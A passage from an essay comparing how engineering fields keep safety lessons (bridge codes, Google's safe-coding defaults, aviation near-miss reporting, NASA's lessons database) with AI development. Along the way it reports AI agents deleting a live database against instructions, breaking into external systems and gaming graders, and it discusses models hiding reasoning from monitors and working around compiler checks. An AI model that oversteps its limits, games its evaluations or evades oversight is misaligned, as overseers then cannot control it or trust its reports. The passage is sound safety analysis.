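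This objection is strong against fixing technical details permanently, but less so against binding procedures. British engineers have replaced the box-girder formulae twice since 1973, first with the national standard and then with the European one. Independent checks and approval in principle have lasted for more than fifty years because they don't depend on any particular formula. A rule could likewise require an AI developer to tell an outside reviewer, before a large training run, how it will score the model and what the scoring program will be able to read.

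That reviewer would not have caught the technical error that exposed the reasoning at Anthropic, because the company's plan was sound. Merrison's committee foresaw a similar difficulty with bridges, so it wanted a second independent check on how the contractor put the bridge up. For AI, somebody would need to examine samples from the training run itself.

Regulators could already make some technical details binding. Isolating a program that might attack other computers was good practice long before language models existed, and will probably remain so after they are replaced. Other rules could be temporary, as Merrison's were meant to be. For example, a ban on scoring a model's written reasoning could expire after two years unless regulators renewed it. The rule could include the reason for the ban, so that regulators could tell whether that reason still applied.

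Rapid replacement does help new rules take hold sooner. Sixteen years after Florida's building code took effect, most houses in Mexico Beach still predated it. A rule for new AI models would cover most models in use within a year or two, although developers can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

It is harder to settle who pays for caution that turns out to be unnecessary. In 1971 the British government promised to pay for strengthening trunk-road bridges and to help with the cost of other main roads, which must have made the rules easier to accept. An AI company that delays a model for a check it would have passed anyway pays for the delay itself, and may lose customers to a competitor that didn't wait. A rule that binds all AI companies removes much of that disadvantage, which no company's own framework can do.

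## Tools and defaults that prevent the known mistake

A rule in a code protects people only if somebody follows it. Engineers can also build a lesson into a tool, which then protects people who have never heard of the lesson. Ideally, the tool does the safe thing by default, when its user makes no choice. Google has published some of the most detailed results, for its web applications and Android phones. The figures are the company's own, but they include flaws that outsiders found and reported for a reward.

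### A database query that won't compile

Prepared statements stop SQL injection, but only when programmers use them. *Safe Coding* (Kern, 2025) describes how Google, where Kern works on security, made the unsafe alternative hard to use. Kern argues that teaching developers and looking for their mistakes had not reduced such flaws enough, because ordinary programming tools made those mistakes too easy to make.

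An ordinary database function accepts any text as a command, whoever wrote it. Google's replacement accepts only a special type of value, and programmers can build that value only from text written in the program itself. Suppose a shop wants to list its orders from one city, which a visitor types in:

```
query.Append("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE city = ")
query.Append(city)
```

The second line causes an error because the city came from outside. The compiler, which translates the programmer's text into a working program, stops there, so the programmer has to use a prepared statement instead.

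In a large program, the dangerous line may sit inside a function that hundreds of other parts use. A reviewer can't tell whether the line is safe by reading it alone, because that depends on what each of those parts sends. With the special type, the compiler checks every use, and specialists need to examine only the short piece of code that builds the commands.

Google blocks the old function by default, but a few programs need it. A programmer who wants to use it must ask security specialists to add her code to a list of exceptions, much as a British bridge designer must apply for a departure from the standard. Anyone else who tries to use it sees an error message pointing to the safe version, so a newcomer gets the advice when she is about to make the mistake rather than in a course two years earlier.

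According to Kern, hundreds of Google's applications use the new database functions, and nobody has reported an SQL injection flaw in them for more than a decade. A small team maintains the tools for thousands of developers.

Google treated cross-site scripting similarly. If someone types program code as the title of a photo album, the framework (the ready-made code that developers build a site on) converts the special characters so that other people's browsers display the code instead of running it. *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile* describes how Google also replaced the browser functions most open to this attack. A checker rejects any program that still uses the originals.

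Google's *Secure by Design* reports that cross-site scripting reports at the company have fallen by more than a factor of ten, even though Google runs many more applications than before and pays more for each report. Over three years, hundreds of applications that fully adopted the hardened frameworks averaged less than one report a year combined. Google Photos, which used the frameworks from the beginning, has never had one.

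Converting special characters explains only part of Google's results. The frameworks switch on 21 protections, 11 of them against injection, and an attacker would typically have to get past three at once. Google's figures don't separate the protections' effects, so a company that copied only one shouldn't expect the same results.

### Memory errors in Android

Suppose a program reserves room for 42 numbers and then, because of a miscalculation, writes a 50th. That number overwrites whatever lies past the end of the list in memory, and an attacker who can choose the number may be able to take over the program. In C and C++, programmers must prevent such memory errors themselves. Memory-safe languages, such as Java, Kotlin and Rust, prevent most of them by default. They check that each position is within the list while the program runs, and Rust's compiler also rejects many kinds of unsafe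 code before it runs.

The Android team began to favour memory-safe languages for new code in about 2019. The figures below come from Google (2022), Google (2024) and Vander Stoep (2025), in *Rust in Android*:

| Year | Memory errors as a share of Android vulnerabilities | Number of memory errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 76% | 223 |
| 2022 | 36% | 85 |
| 2024 | 24% | 36, projected from 27 by September |
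| 2025 | under 20% | not given |

The number of memory errors in Android fell by 84% between 2019 and 2024, so the improvement is real. But their share of all Android vulnerabilities fell partly because other kinds became more common. Judging by the figures, those other vulnerabilities roughly doubled between 2019 and 2022, from about 70 to about 150.

The team achieved this without replacing most of the old code. In 2024 the majority of Android's code was still in unsafe languages, but people kept finding and fixing its flaws. If a flaw lasts λ years on average, the share of flaws remaining after t years is e^(−t/λ). With an average of 2.5 years, which Google uses in a simulation based on projects like Android, 14% remain after five years, so new code would have about seven times as many flaws per line as five-year-old code. Flaws lasted longer in a study of open-source software, which lowers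 the ratio to 3.4. Old software can get safer as long as somebody maintains it, unlike Florida's old houses, which didn't get stronger while builders put up better ones.

Google lists other changes over the same period: a hardened memory allocator (which hands out memory to programs), several new error detectors and more fuzzing (feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes). It cautions that the correlation may not be causal, but adds that other projects adopted these tools without a similar change in their mix of flaws. That is a good reason to think the languages mattered most.

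Android contained about 5 million lines of Rust by late 2025, and the team had found one potential memory vulnerability in them. Vander Stoep puts the historical rate for C and C++ at about 1,000 vulnerabilities per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. This comparison somewhat overstates Rust's advantage, because people have had much longer to look for flaws in the older code. But even if they had missed 99 out of every 100 flaws in the Rust code, its rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

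Rust also saved the team time. Reviewers spent about 25% less time on Rust changes than on C++ changes, and developers had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. A manager under pressure to release a product has little reason to override a safety lesson that speeds up the work. Most remedies in AI development don't speed up the work.

### Where defaults stop protecting people

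Old code remains the biggest gap, because its flaws disappear slowly and some are never found. AI may make it easier to rewrite. Google's *Scaling Memory Safety* describes using AI to translate giflib, an old C library for GIF images, into Rust. InfoQ's *Google Rewrites Critical C Dependencies to Rust Using AI and Differential Fuzzing* (2026) reports that the new version ran as fast as the old one, but that people still had to oversee the translation. Memory-safe languages also leave many other flaws to fix. Android's bulletins listed about 20 vulnerabilities a month in 2022, while its November 2026 updates fixed more than 200 (Arghire, 2026, *Android's November 2026 Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). The two counts may not cover the same components.

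Programmers can switch protections off, sometimes for good reasons. A phone's operating system has to control hardware in ways Rust's compiler can't check, so Rust lets programmers mark a block of code as unsafe and take responsibility for it. About 4% of Android's Rust code is in such blocks. The one potential vulnerability was in unsafe code in an image library. A second default limited the damage. The hardened allocator leaves guard areas around large pieces of memory, so the faulty program crashed instead of silently overwriting other memory. Developers fixed the flaw before release. Some phones don't use that allocator, and Google is still working with manufacturers to make it mandatory.

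The protective layer can itself have flaws. In November 2026 a Microsoft laboratory used an AI scanner to find memory errors in Rust's standard library, on which nearly all Rust programs depend. Bae (2026) reports in *Memory Safety Bugs in Rust Standard Library* that some could affect a programmer who had written only safe code. The errors came from unsafe code inside the library that wrongly relied on, for example, other people's code being correct. A mistake in a shared layer can put many programs at risk, but one fix can protect them all once their developers update.

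A new platform usually starts with none of these protections, since nobody yet knows which mistakes to prevent. PHP programmers waited years for database functions that supported prepared statements, and companies connected language models to email and files before anyone had a good defence against prompt injection.

People who rely on a default may also fail to recognise the hazard elsewhere. A programmer who moves from Google to a start-up may assume that a database function that accepts any text is safe because the code compiles without errors. Bridge designers gave up Roebling's stays in a similar way. Google's figures can't measure how often this happens, because they cover only people who still have the tools. The Android team evidently sees some danger, since it began adding a module on unsafe code to its Rust training after the near miss.

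### What AI developers can build in

The rule against scoring a model's written reasoning would be fairly easy to build into training software. The software could send the scoring program only the model's answer and actions, and require a specialist's approval for any exception. An engineer who had never heard of the rule would then follow it by default.

Developers can also test whether the separation works. Redwood Research suggests taking random training attempts, changing only the reasoning, and checking whether the score changes. Scores may vary a little by chance, but a larger difference would show that the reasoning affects the score. Redwood estimates that Anthropic would have needed a couple of person-weeks to set up a process that caught most faulty training tasks before use.

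OpenAI's automatic detector is the best public example of such a safeguard. It found that the affected grader had scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training, and Redwood Research thinks it is plausible that the detector will reliably prevent this particular mistake at OpenAI. A check that runs before training would be even better.

Even if software always keeps the reasoning field away from the scoring program, it protects only what the model writes in that field, and it can't detect whether the model has put its reasoning elsewhere. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood thinks Anthropic's models sometimes reason in the answer itself, which developers have to score. He suspects this has affected the models' reasoning more than the accidental errors did.

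Isolation is also a suitable default. When OpenAI launched its coding agent Codex in May 2025, the agent worked without internet access. A few weeks later users could turn access on, but it stayed off by default. A company could set up its safety tests the same way and require someone outside the testing team to approve any connection. This arrangement might have prompted a useful argument before the UK AI Security Institute's test, but it would not have stopped OpenAI's agents, which were already supposed to be isolated.

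For other failures, developers can only build in a test. Programmers routinely keep a test for each fault they have fixed and run it on every new version. OpenAI has published 13 evaluations, covering 24 test environments, that measure how well a monitor can understand a model from its reasoning. They are meant to help OpenAI track changes from one model to the next. OpenAI's release checks for flattery serve a similar purpose.

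New tests are worth running on old models too. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, an ability that could help a model hide its intentions. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

A test for a model's behaviour provides much weaker protection than a compiler. Google's database tools rule out a type of flaw in every program that uses them properly, whereas a flattery test covers only a sample of conversations, and the developer must still decide whether the result is good enough. Redwood Research warns that if developers train a model on examples resembling their tests, it may learn to recognise tests rather than to behave well. Developers would need to keep some tests out of training, and the software could also enforce that separation.

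Nobody yet has a complete remedy for prompt injection or flattery, so no tool can build one in. A tool can still limit what an assistant does after reading untrusted text. Developers should describe such limits carefully, because a user who believes that the tool "prevents" prompt injection may give it more access than is safe.

### When an AI agent uses the tools

AI agents now write much of the code that these tools check. They suit the tools in one respect, because an agent that gets a clear error message can correct its code immediately and won't complain about the delay. The compiler also applies the same rules to agents as to people, whatever the agents learned in training.

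But Kern designed his method for well-intentioned developers who make mistakes. He describes how a programmer could get around the database tool by rebuilding a visitor's text one character at a time from a list of characters written in the program. The compiler would accept the result. Kern says this hasn't been a significant problem at Google because trusted developers can see that such code is inappropriate. An agent whose training rewarded it for getting programs to work may be more willing to try this workaround, and may think of it sooner.

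Companies also give agents standing instructions, usually in a text file that the agent reads at the start of each task. Many agents remember little or nothing from one task to the next, so the file is an easy way to teach them a rule and its reason each time. The company can update it the same day it learns a lesson. But everything else the model reads also affects what it does, so it may not follow the instructions.

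In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live database after he had told it not to change anything. Replit's chief executive then announced that the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones, replacing the instruction the customer had relied on with a default. Similarly, telling Claude Mythos 5 that its target was a real person had not made it attack less often.

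Training can carry a lesson to every copy of a model without anyone having to write it in a file. But it guarantees no more than a file does, since the coding models that had learned about SQL injection still wrote unsafe programs. Recent evidence about whether models stay within limits is mixed. Dragan and Popa report that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to elicit sabotage, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. Software limits aren't automatically secure against a capable agent either, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got through several technical barriers.

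Technical limits work better if the agent can't change them. At Google, a programmer can't add her own code to the list of exceptions, because the specialists control it. A company that lets an agent edit such a list, or the settings that isolate the agent, is relying on the agent's good behaviour again. Keeping those permissions with people slows the work down, and reviewers who get too many requests may start approving them without reading them. Kern found that the arrangement lasts only if developers almost never need an exception, so somebody has to build safe ways to do nearly everything an agent might legitimately want to do.

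## Incident databases and reporting duties

Nobody can write a rule or build a tool to prevent a failure they have never heard of. For one company to learn from another's accident, people have to report the accident, work out why it happened, and store the finding. Years later, a designer with a similar problem has to find the record and change the design in response. If each of these five steps worked 80% of the time, only about a third of accidents would make a later design safer (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33).

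### How aviation collects near misses

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a controller's clearance, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* lists both flights among the events that led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), and notes that United's warning was "shared within company only".

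Since 1976, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have sent voluntary reports of mistakes and hazards to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The FAA pays for the system, but NASA runs it, because pilots would hesitate to report their mistakes to the agency that can suspend their licences. According to AOPA, an association of private pilots, the airline pilots' union insisted on this separation, and the FAA's deputy administrator fought his own bureaucracy for a strong promise of immunity.

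Under that promise, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still find that there was a violation. Deliberate violations, crimes and accidents don't qualify, and neither does anyone the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years.

Two ASRS analysts read each report within five working days. They may phone the reporter for details, and they combine reports of the same event. They then remove the names and destroy the originals. By the end of 2023, ASRS had received more than 2 million reports and sent 7,436 safety alerts, about one for every 278 reports.

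ASRS can't order anyone to fix anything, so it sends alerts to organisations that can. After an alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport promised to enlarge a painted X on closed pavement and move it nearer the runway, even though the existing marking met the standards. After another alert, the FAA found that pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for a holding pattern, and said it would correct them.

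A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Its investigators examine wreckage, flight recorders and maintenance records, and they can criticise the FAA because they don't work for it. But the NTSB can only make recommendations, while the FAA has the power to ground a plane or order a modification.

Even after an incident is reported and analyzed, the regulator's response can be inadequate. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions about a runaway stabilizer to the flight manual. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the software. The FAA let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and a second 737 MAX crashed in March 2019.

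### Do the reports make flying safer?

The number of ASRS reports doesn't show how often anything happens. The FAA warns that people report only some events, that their reasons for reporting differ, and that nobody checks most of the accounts. It therefore advises against using the reports to measure trends. Suppose pilots make a certain mistake 1,000 times in one year and report 10% of cases. If they later make it 500 times a year but report 40%, the number of reports doubles from 100 to 200 even though the mistake is half as common. Changes in air traffic also affect the number of reports, which fell by 39% in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet.

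This makes it hard to tell whether reporting prevents accidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, write that incident monitoring has made aviation, nuclear power and healthcare safer, but they offer this as background and don't test it. NASA's briefing gives figures for reports, alerts and corrections, but not for accidents avoided. The corrections are good evidence that a report can lead to a change, but we don't know how many crashes those changes prevented.

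ASRS staff will also search the database for anyone in aviation who asks. According to the briefing, between 2014 and 2023 the FAA asked 58 times, airlines 43 times, the NTSB 34 times and aircraft manufacturers, who design the aeroplanes, once. Manufacturers may prefer to search the public version themselves, as it handles more than 2,000 queries a month.

### The database that NASA's managers didn't use

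NASA has had less success with a database for its own staff. Its Lessons Learned Information System went online in 1994, and NASA instructed project managers to consult it before major milestones and to add their own lessons. In 1999 NASA lost two spacecraft at Mars, and its investigators suspected that projects were not applying past lessons. Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to find out whether they were.

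GAO's *Survey of NASA's Lessons Learned Process* (2001) covered 192 managers, who oversaw about 240 programmes and projects. Of these managers, 27% didn't know NASA's lessons-learned system existed, and only 17.5% had ever applied a lesson from it (Nextgov, 2001). Only 23% had ever entered one (Government Executive, *NASA managers not sharing lessons learned, report says*, 2002).

The full audit, GAO's *NASA* (2002), found problems at nearly every step. Managers were reluctant to report failures that might make them look bad. The system held more than 900 lessons, and nobody checked after entry whether they were still current. One manager complained of having to weed through irrelevant lessons to find the few "jewels". NASA counted how often people opened the database but not how often a lesson changed a project.

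NASA managers told GAO that they learned mainly from project reviews and from talking to colleagues. But the agency had tripled its number of projects during the 1990s while losing experienced staff to retirements and cuts, so more managers were relying on fewer colleagues who remembered past lessons.

Ten years later, little had improved. The NASA Office of Inspector General's *Review of NASA's Lessons Learned Information System* (2012) surveyed the managers of 28 recent missions and found that 16 had used the system and 12 had contributed to it. Until 2007, NASA required managers to submit lessons throughout a project. After that, they could wait until the end, when much of the team might have moved on, and no rule explicitly required them to use the system.

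Lack of money doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle to contributing lessons. Between 2008 and 2010, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory contributed 35 lessons on a budget of $70,000, while the Glenn Research Center contributed five on about $470,000, though some of Glenn's money paid for other work. The inspector general doubted that the system was worth its annual cost of about $780,000. NASA's chief engineer disagreed, but admitted that it wasn't working as intended.

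According to the review, six of NASA's ten centres didn't link their lessons to their engineering standards. Engineers have to follow the standards anyway, so a link beside each rule would lead them to the accident behind it without a search. Kletz asked for something similar in 1976, a note beside every standard explaining its origin. A separate library helps only if people suspect they are about to repeat a mistake, and people who don't know the lesson have little reason to suspect that.

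### Ten engineers at a space centre

Software teams have similar trouble, even where a failure could destroy a spacecraft. In *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues interviewed ten engineers who work on flight software at a national space research centre. Two of the ten also co-wrote the study. The researchers compared the answers with those from five pilot interviews in defence, healthcare, manufacturing and the car industry, and found them similar.

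None of the ten engineers described a formal process for learning from failures, and all of them had seen the same kinds of failure recur. Half said that nobody wrote the lessons down. A wiki held some lessons, but most of the engineers barely knew about it, and one said that you usually couldn't find a page unless somebody sent you the link. Instead, they all took their problems to the same senior colleague. That colleague recalled a project manager phoning in tears because a satellite wouldn't start, and recognised the fault at once because a fix had existed for three months.

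Six of the ten engineers said that their team lost knowledge when people left. One, whose senior colleague left soon after she arrived, said that "so much knowledge was just gone within seconds". This supports Kletz, but the satellite story fits his account less well, because the person who knew about the fault hadn't left and the knowledge still hadn't reached the project that needed it. Every engineer also complained of having no time to study failures, which would be a problem even if nobody ever left.

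The engineers on one team, however, wrote a guideline on how to avoid a problem that had come back. Newcomers followed it, and the problem stopped.

This is a small study of one department, and it relies on what people remembered and chose to tell a summer intern. It can't show how many failures a better system would have prevented. It is useful because it describes how a wiki ends up with hardly any readers even though everyone agrees it is a good idea.

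AI may help search these records. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues suggest a chatbot that draws on past failures to advise engineers as they work, and a coding agent could check a thousand records before each task. But it would find only what somebody had written down, and it could not detect that a lesson from 1996 was out of date if nobody had reviewed it.

### Collections of AI incidents

Sean McGregor and colleagues founded the AI Incident Database to stop developers from repeating one another's failures, with aviation as their model. It covers events in which an AI system allegedly caused harm or nearly did. Members of the public submit reports, usually news articles, and editors decide whether each one concerns a new incident or one already in the database. In *Automating AI Failure Tracking*, Russo, Orlando and colleagues (2025) used a version with 815 incidents and 3,805 reports. They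 trained software to suggest which earlier incident a new report belongs to, which would save the editors time.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that collects news stories about AI and puts stories about the same event together. It covers both incidents and hazards, which are events that could plausibly have led to harm.

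General collections like these rarely record what an AI agent was allowed to do or which tools it had. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, built a collection that does. They searched 17 kinds of source, from security advisories to court records, and found 602 candidates. After merging duplicates they had 487 records, each with a link and a word-for-word quotation to support it:

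| Type of record | Records | Cases with real harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the wild | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone reported to the maker | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

The 92 failures without an attacker include the Replit agent that deleted a customer's database. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 tests for agents, and found that all of them involve an attacker. A company that relied on InjecAgent alone could get a perfect score without learning whether its agent might delete a database unprompted. A collection of past failures can be useful even if no designer ever browses it, because testers can use it to find what they have left out.

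The registry can't show how often agents fail, since nobody knows how many agents were running without trouble. Its contents also depend heavily on who looks for flaws. Of the 336 records in the main analysis, 75 came from one website, Embrace the Red, where Johann Rehberger publishes the flaws he finds.

### What news reports leave out

A news story can establish that an agent deleted a database after its user told it not to, but usually not why, and the remedy depends on the cause. The instruction may have dropped out of the text the agent was working from, a tool may have given it a misleading result, or its training may have rewarded finishing the job regardless of the consequences.

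*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator would need to tell an incident's possible causes apart: logs of what the agent read and did, its written reasoning, documentation of how the developer built and instructed it, and details of its tools. Public databases have almost none of this, because companies treat it as confidential and much of it contains users' private data. The databases also don't record what the developers knew beforehand, so they rarely help to tell a forgotten lesson from an overridden one.

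Counts from news reports are no more reliable than counts from ASRS. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a rising total may mean more harm per use of AI, more people using it, or more journalists writing about it. They searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found two cases in 2024 and at least 10,014 in 2025. But the 2025 figure came from only 12 entries, and nearly all of it came from three that described large groups of users. One of those three was based on a statement by OpenAI, so a single company's decision to publish a number can look like a large rise in harm.

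The broadest study of what happens after AI incidents gives no example of a developer changing its product after reading about another company's failure in a database. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026) used language models to extract the reported responses to 9,705 entries in three incident collections. In its examples, OpenAI changed how ChatGPT answers people in distress after public criticism, and Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, hired safety staff after a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Both companies were reacting to their own incidents and to pressure from critics and courts.

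Such changes may go unrecorded, because news outlets don't report the mistakes engineers avoid. Russo and colleagues report that researchers, teachers and people drafting regulations do use the AI Incident Database. But its founders' hope of preventing repeated failures still rests more on the analogy with aviation than on evidence from AI.

### What the law requires companies to report

News stories are the main source because, until recently, no law made AI developers report anything. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the definitions in three new laws: the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

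| | EU AI Act | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Providers of high-risk systems and of the most powerful general-purpose models | Developers of the most powerful models | Developers of the most powerful models |
| What triggers a report | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some deception of the developer by a model | Same definition as California |
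| Deadline | For high-risk systems, 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Near misses | No | Only the deception clause | Only the deception clause |
| Must anyone publish the reports? | No | No | No |

The deception clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring. It applies only if the deception clearly raises the risk of catastrophe and didn't occur in a test designed to provoke such deception.

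These AI laws mostly require reports after accidents, whereas ASRS takes reports of hazards and mistakes that hurt nobody and gives no immunity for accidents. The break-in at Hugging Face might not have been reportable in California, since nobody was injured and lawyers could dispute whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. None of the three laws would require a company to report that its scoring program had been reading a model's written reasoning, although other developers could learn a great deal from that mistake.

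Other developers are also unlikely to see the reports that companies do file. Mengesha and colleagues note that European reports go to different authorities and that nobody is responsible for combining or sharing them. California's emergency office is due to publish an anonymous summary each year from 2027, which may show how many incidents there were but probably not how to prevent the next one. A regulator can use reports like these to investigate a single company. To pass on a lesson, somebody would have to remove the names and send the rest to everyone who might make the same mistake, as ASRS's analysts do.

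A duty to report every near miss would be hard to carry out, because companies run enormous numbers of agents, many of which do something slightly wrong, and no agreed line separates a near miss from an ordinary error. ASRS has experienced pilots and controllers sort its roughly 106,000 reports a year. An AI version would need specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire. Reporting could start with a few well-defined events, such as an agent leaving its test environment or an error that exposes a model's written reasoning to scoring.

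### What companies disclosed in 2026

AI companies published much more about their failures in 2026 than any of these laws required, though not always promptly. In early September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki forum, an incident the company had not disclosed (MacDonald, 2026, *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*). About two weeks later, OpenAI reported six more incidents and published its plans for a disclosure framework (Kobie, 2026, *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*). The timing suggests the press had some influence, but OpenAI may already have been preparing the framework.

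By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the latest batch included two that OpenAI rated as critical but did not discover or disclose until months later. In one June case, an agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government didn't hear about it until September. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned activity by its agents.

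Some of the delay probably came from failing to notice the incidents. A company can't report what it hasn't detected, and automatic monitors miss a lot. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A legal deadline doesn't help much with late detection if it starts running only when the company finds out. If a company knows about an incident but delays reporting it, the victims don't know to check their own systems or change their passwords.

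Company disclosures have a great advantage over news reports because the company has the logs. METR could investigate what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face because it studied their reasoning as well as their actions. Its investigation is the closest the AI industry has come to an accident board's report. But METR depends on a developer's cooperation, whereas the NTSB can legally demand an airline's records.

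Detailed disclosure also seems to have prompted at least one other developer to act. OpenAI built its detector for exposed written reasoning after Anthropic had disclosed that error and Redwood Research had analysed it. In this case all five steps worked within months, without an incident database. It helped that the field is still small enough for researchers at rival companies to read the same articles.

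Companies may not stay this open, because lawyers at other developers will have noticed California's lawsuit over the Hugging Face break-in. ASRS's immunity excludes accidents, so an exact copy of it wouldn't have protected OpenAI. There are good reasons not to extend immunity to accidents. A pilot who makes a dangerous mistake is usually on the plane, whereas most of the people an AI company might harm have no connection with it. Immunity for near misses alone would be easier to defend. It would give a company a reason to report an agent that escaped and did no damage, while leaving the company liable if an escaped agent did cause damage.

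ASRS also takes its reports from individuals, who don't need their employer's permission, while the AI laws depend mainly on companies reporting themselves. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI is introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally. This may well catch errors sooner, but other developers may not learn of them, just as United's internal warning about the mountain near Dulles didn't reach other airlines.

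## Courses, apprenticeship and professional licences

Most newcomers learn from what their teachers assign and later from the colleagues who check their work, and will never search an incident database. In a few professions, they must also pass an exam before they can practise without supervision.

### What the textbooks left out

Taylor and Sakharkar (2019), in *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, examined seven database textbooks that the top 50 American computer science departments assigned to undergraduates in the 2010s. Five didn't mention SQL injection, although all seven editions came out after the first public description of the attack. Two contained vulnerable code in their examples of how to write a query.

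Of the 745 database commands in the seven books, 59 included text from a user, and 55 of those used prepared statements, which prevent SQL injection. But the books rarely explained why prepared statements were needed. The most widely assigned book, on the reading lists of 16 courses, had 15 safe examples and no mention of SQL injection. Its readers learned a rule without the reason for it, like the ICI designers who had forgotten why compressor houses were open. If they later found an unsafe query in an online tutorial, they could not have known from the book that it was worse than the book's own examples.

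Another textbook printed an unsafe command and a safe one in the same listing, and did not explain which to avoid until two pages later. A student looking for something to copy would have come to the unsafe one first.

The survey didn't cover lectures, which may have filled these gaps. But students often keep a textbook for reference after they have forgotten the lectures. The problem should be fairly easy to fix, because just three books accounted for 81% of the courses.

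### Knowing a rule and applying it

Good teaching may still not be enough. A website should store the output of a function that is very hard to reverse, rather than the password itself, so that a thief who copies the database can't easily read the passwords. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues, in *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (2018), gave 40 computer science students a task that involved storing passwords. Of the 20 students told to store them securely, 14 tried to, compared with only two of the 20 who got no such instruction.

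Many of the students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real company. The researchers therefore posed as a client with a new social network and hired 43 freelance programmers for €100 or €200 each, as The Register (2019) describes. The freelancers did much the same as the students. The paper on this experiment, *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* (2019), reports that they didn't store passwords securely unless the client asked, and that some used outdated methods.

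*Replication* (Danilova, Naiakshina and colleagues, 2020) repeated the experiment with freelancers who knew they were in a study. Of the 22 who were asked to store passwords securely, 15 did so, compared with 5 of the 21 who weren't asked. If the two groups were equally skilled, only about a third of the freelancers who could store passwords securely did so without being asked. Some of those who were asked may not have known the method beforehand and looked it up.

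These results make the third of the four questions, whether people knew the lesson, hard to answer. Many of the programmers could have explained the lesson if someone had brought it up, but they lacked the skill to recognise that it applied while they were trying to make a login page work. A single request from the client nearly tripled the share of secure programs, which suggests that a well-timed reminder can help a lot.

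Stories about failures might also help people recognise danger. In 2006 the psychologists Wendy Joung, Beryl Hesketh and Andrew Neal trained firefighters with accounts of past incidents. Firefighters who read versions in which the commanders made serious errors did somewhat better on new scenarios than those who read versions without the errors. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to real fires, and people may forget the stories as quickly as the chemical workers Throness interviewed forgot real incidents.

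### What AI developers study

University courses in machine learning mostly teach people how to train models. In 2020 Natalie Garrett, Nathan Beard and Casey Fiesler examined 31 American courses on AI ethics and 20 technical AI courses that included some ethics. Bias was a common subject. Studying it would have prepared students for some recorded failures, such as the medical program that underestimated how ill Black patients were, but not for a model that tampers with its tests.

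Specialist courses cover much more. *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics and Society*, a 2024 textbook by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, has a chapter on safety engineering that explains how accidents happen in complex systems. The non-profit BlueDot Impact has taught several thousand people online. ARENA, a programme in London, spends about a month teaching programmers the technical skills for safety research. MATS pairs aspiring researchers with experienced ones for several months, which is close to an apprenticeship.

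People generally apply to these programmes because they already care about AI safety. An engineer who joins an AI company to build training tasks may never take one, even though she could accidentally let the scoring program read a model's reasoning. Printed material also goes out of date quickly. Hendrycks' textbook appeared before OpenAI published its experiments on penalising written reasoning, so it doesn't cover them.

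Companies could test how well they train engineers as the password researchers did. They could ask new engineers to set up a training task without mentioning the model's written reasoning, then count how many keep that reasoning from the scoring program. A quiz would show only whether engineers remembered the rule when asked about it.

### Apprenticeship and the missing beginners

People usually learn to recognise danger by working beside someone who already can. A newcomer does a small piece of real work, and an experienced colleague reviews it, explains any mistakes and then assigns something harder. An operator who has gone outside a few times with a veteran to check a column knows which instrument readings look odd.

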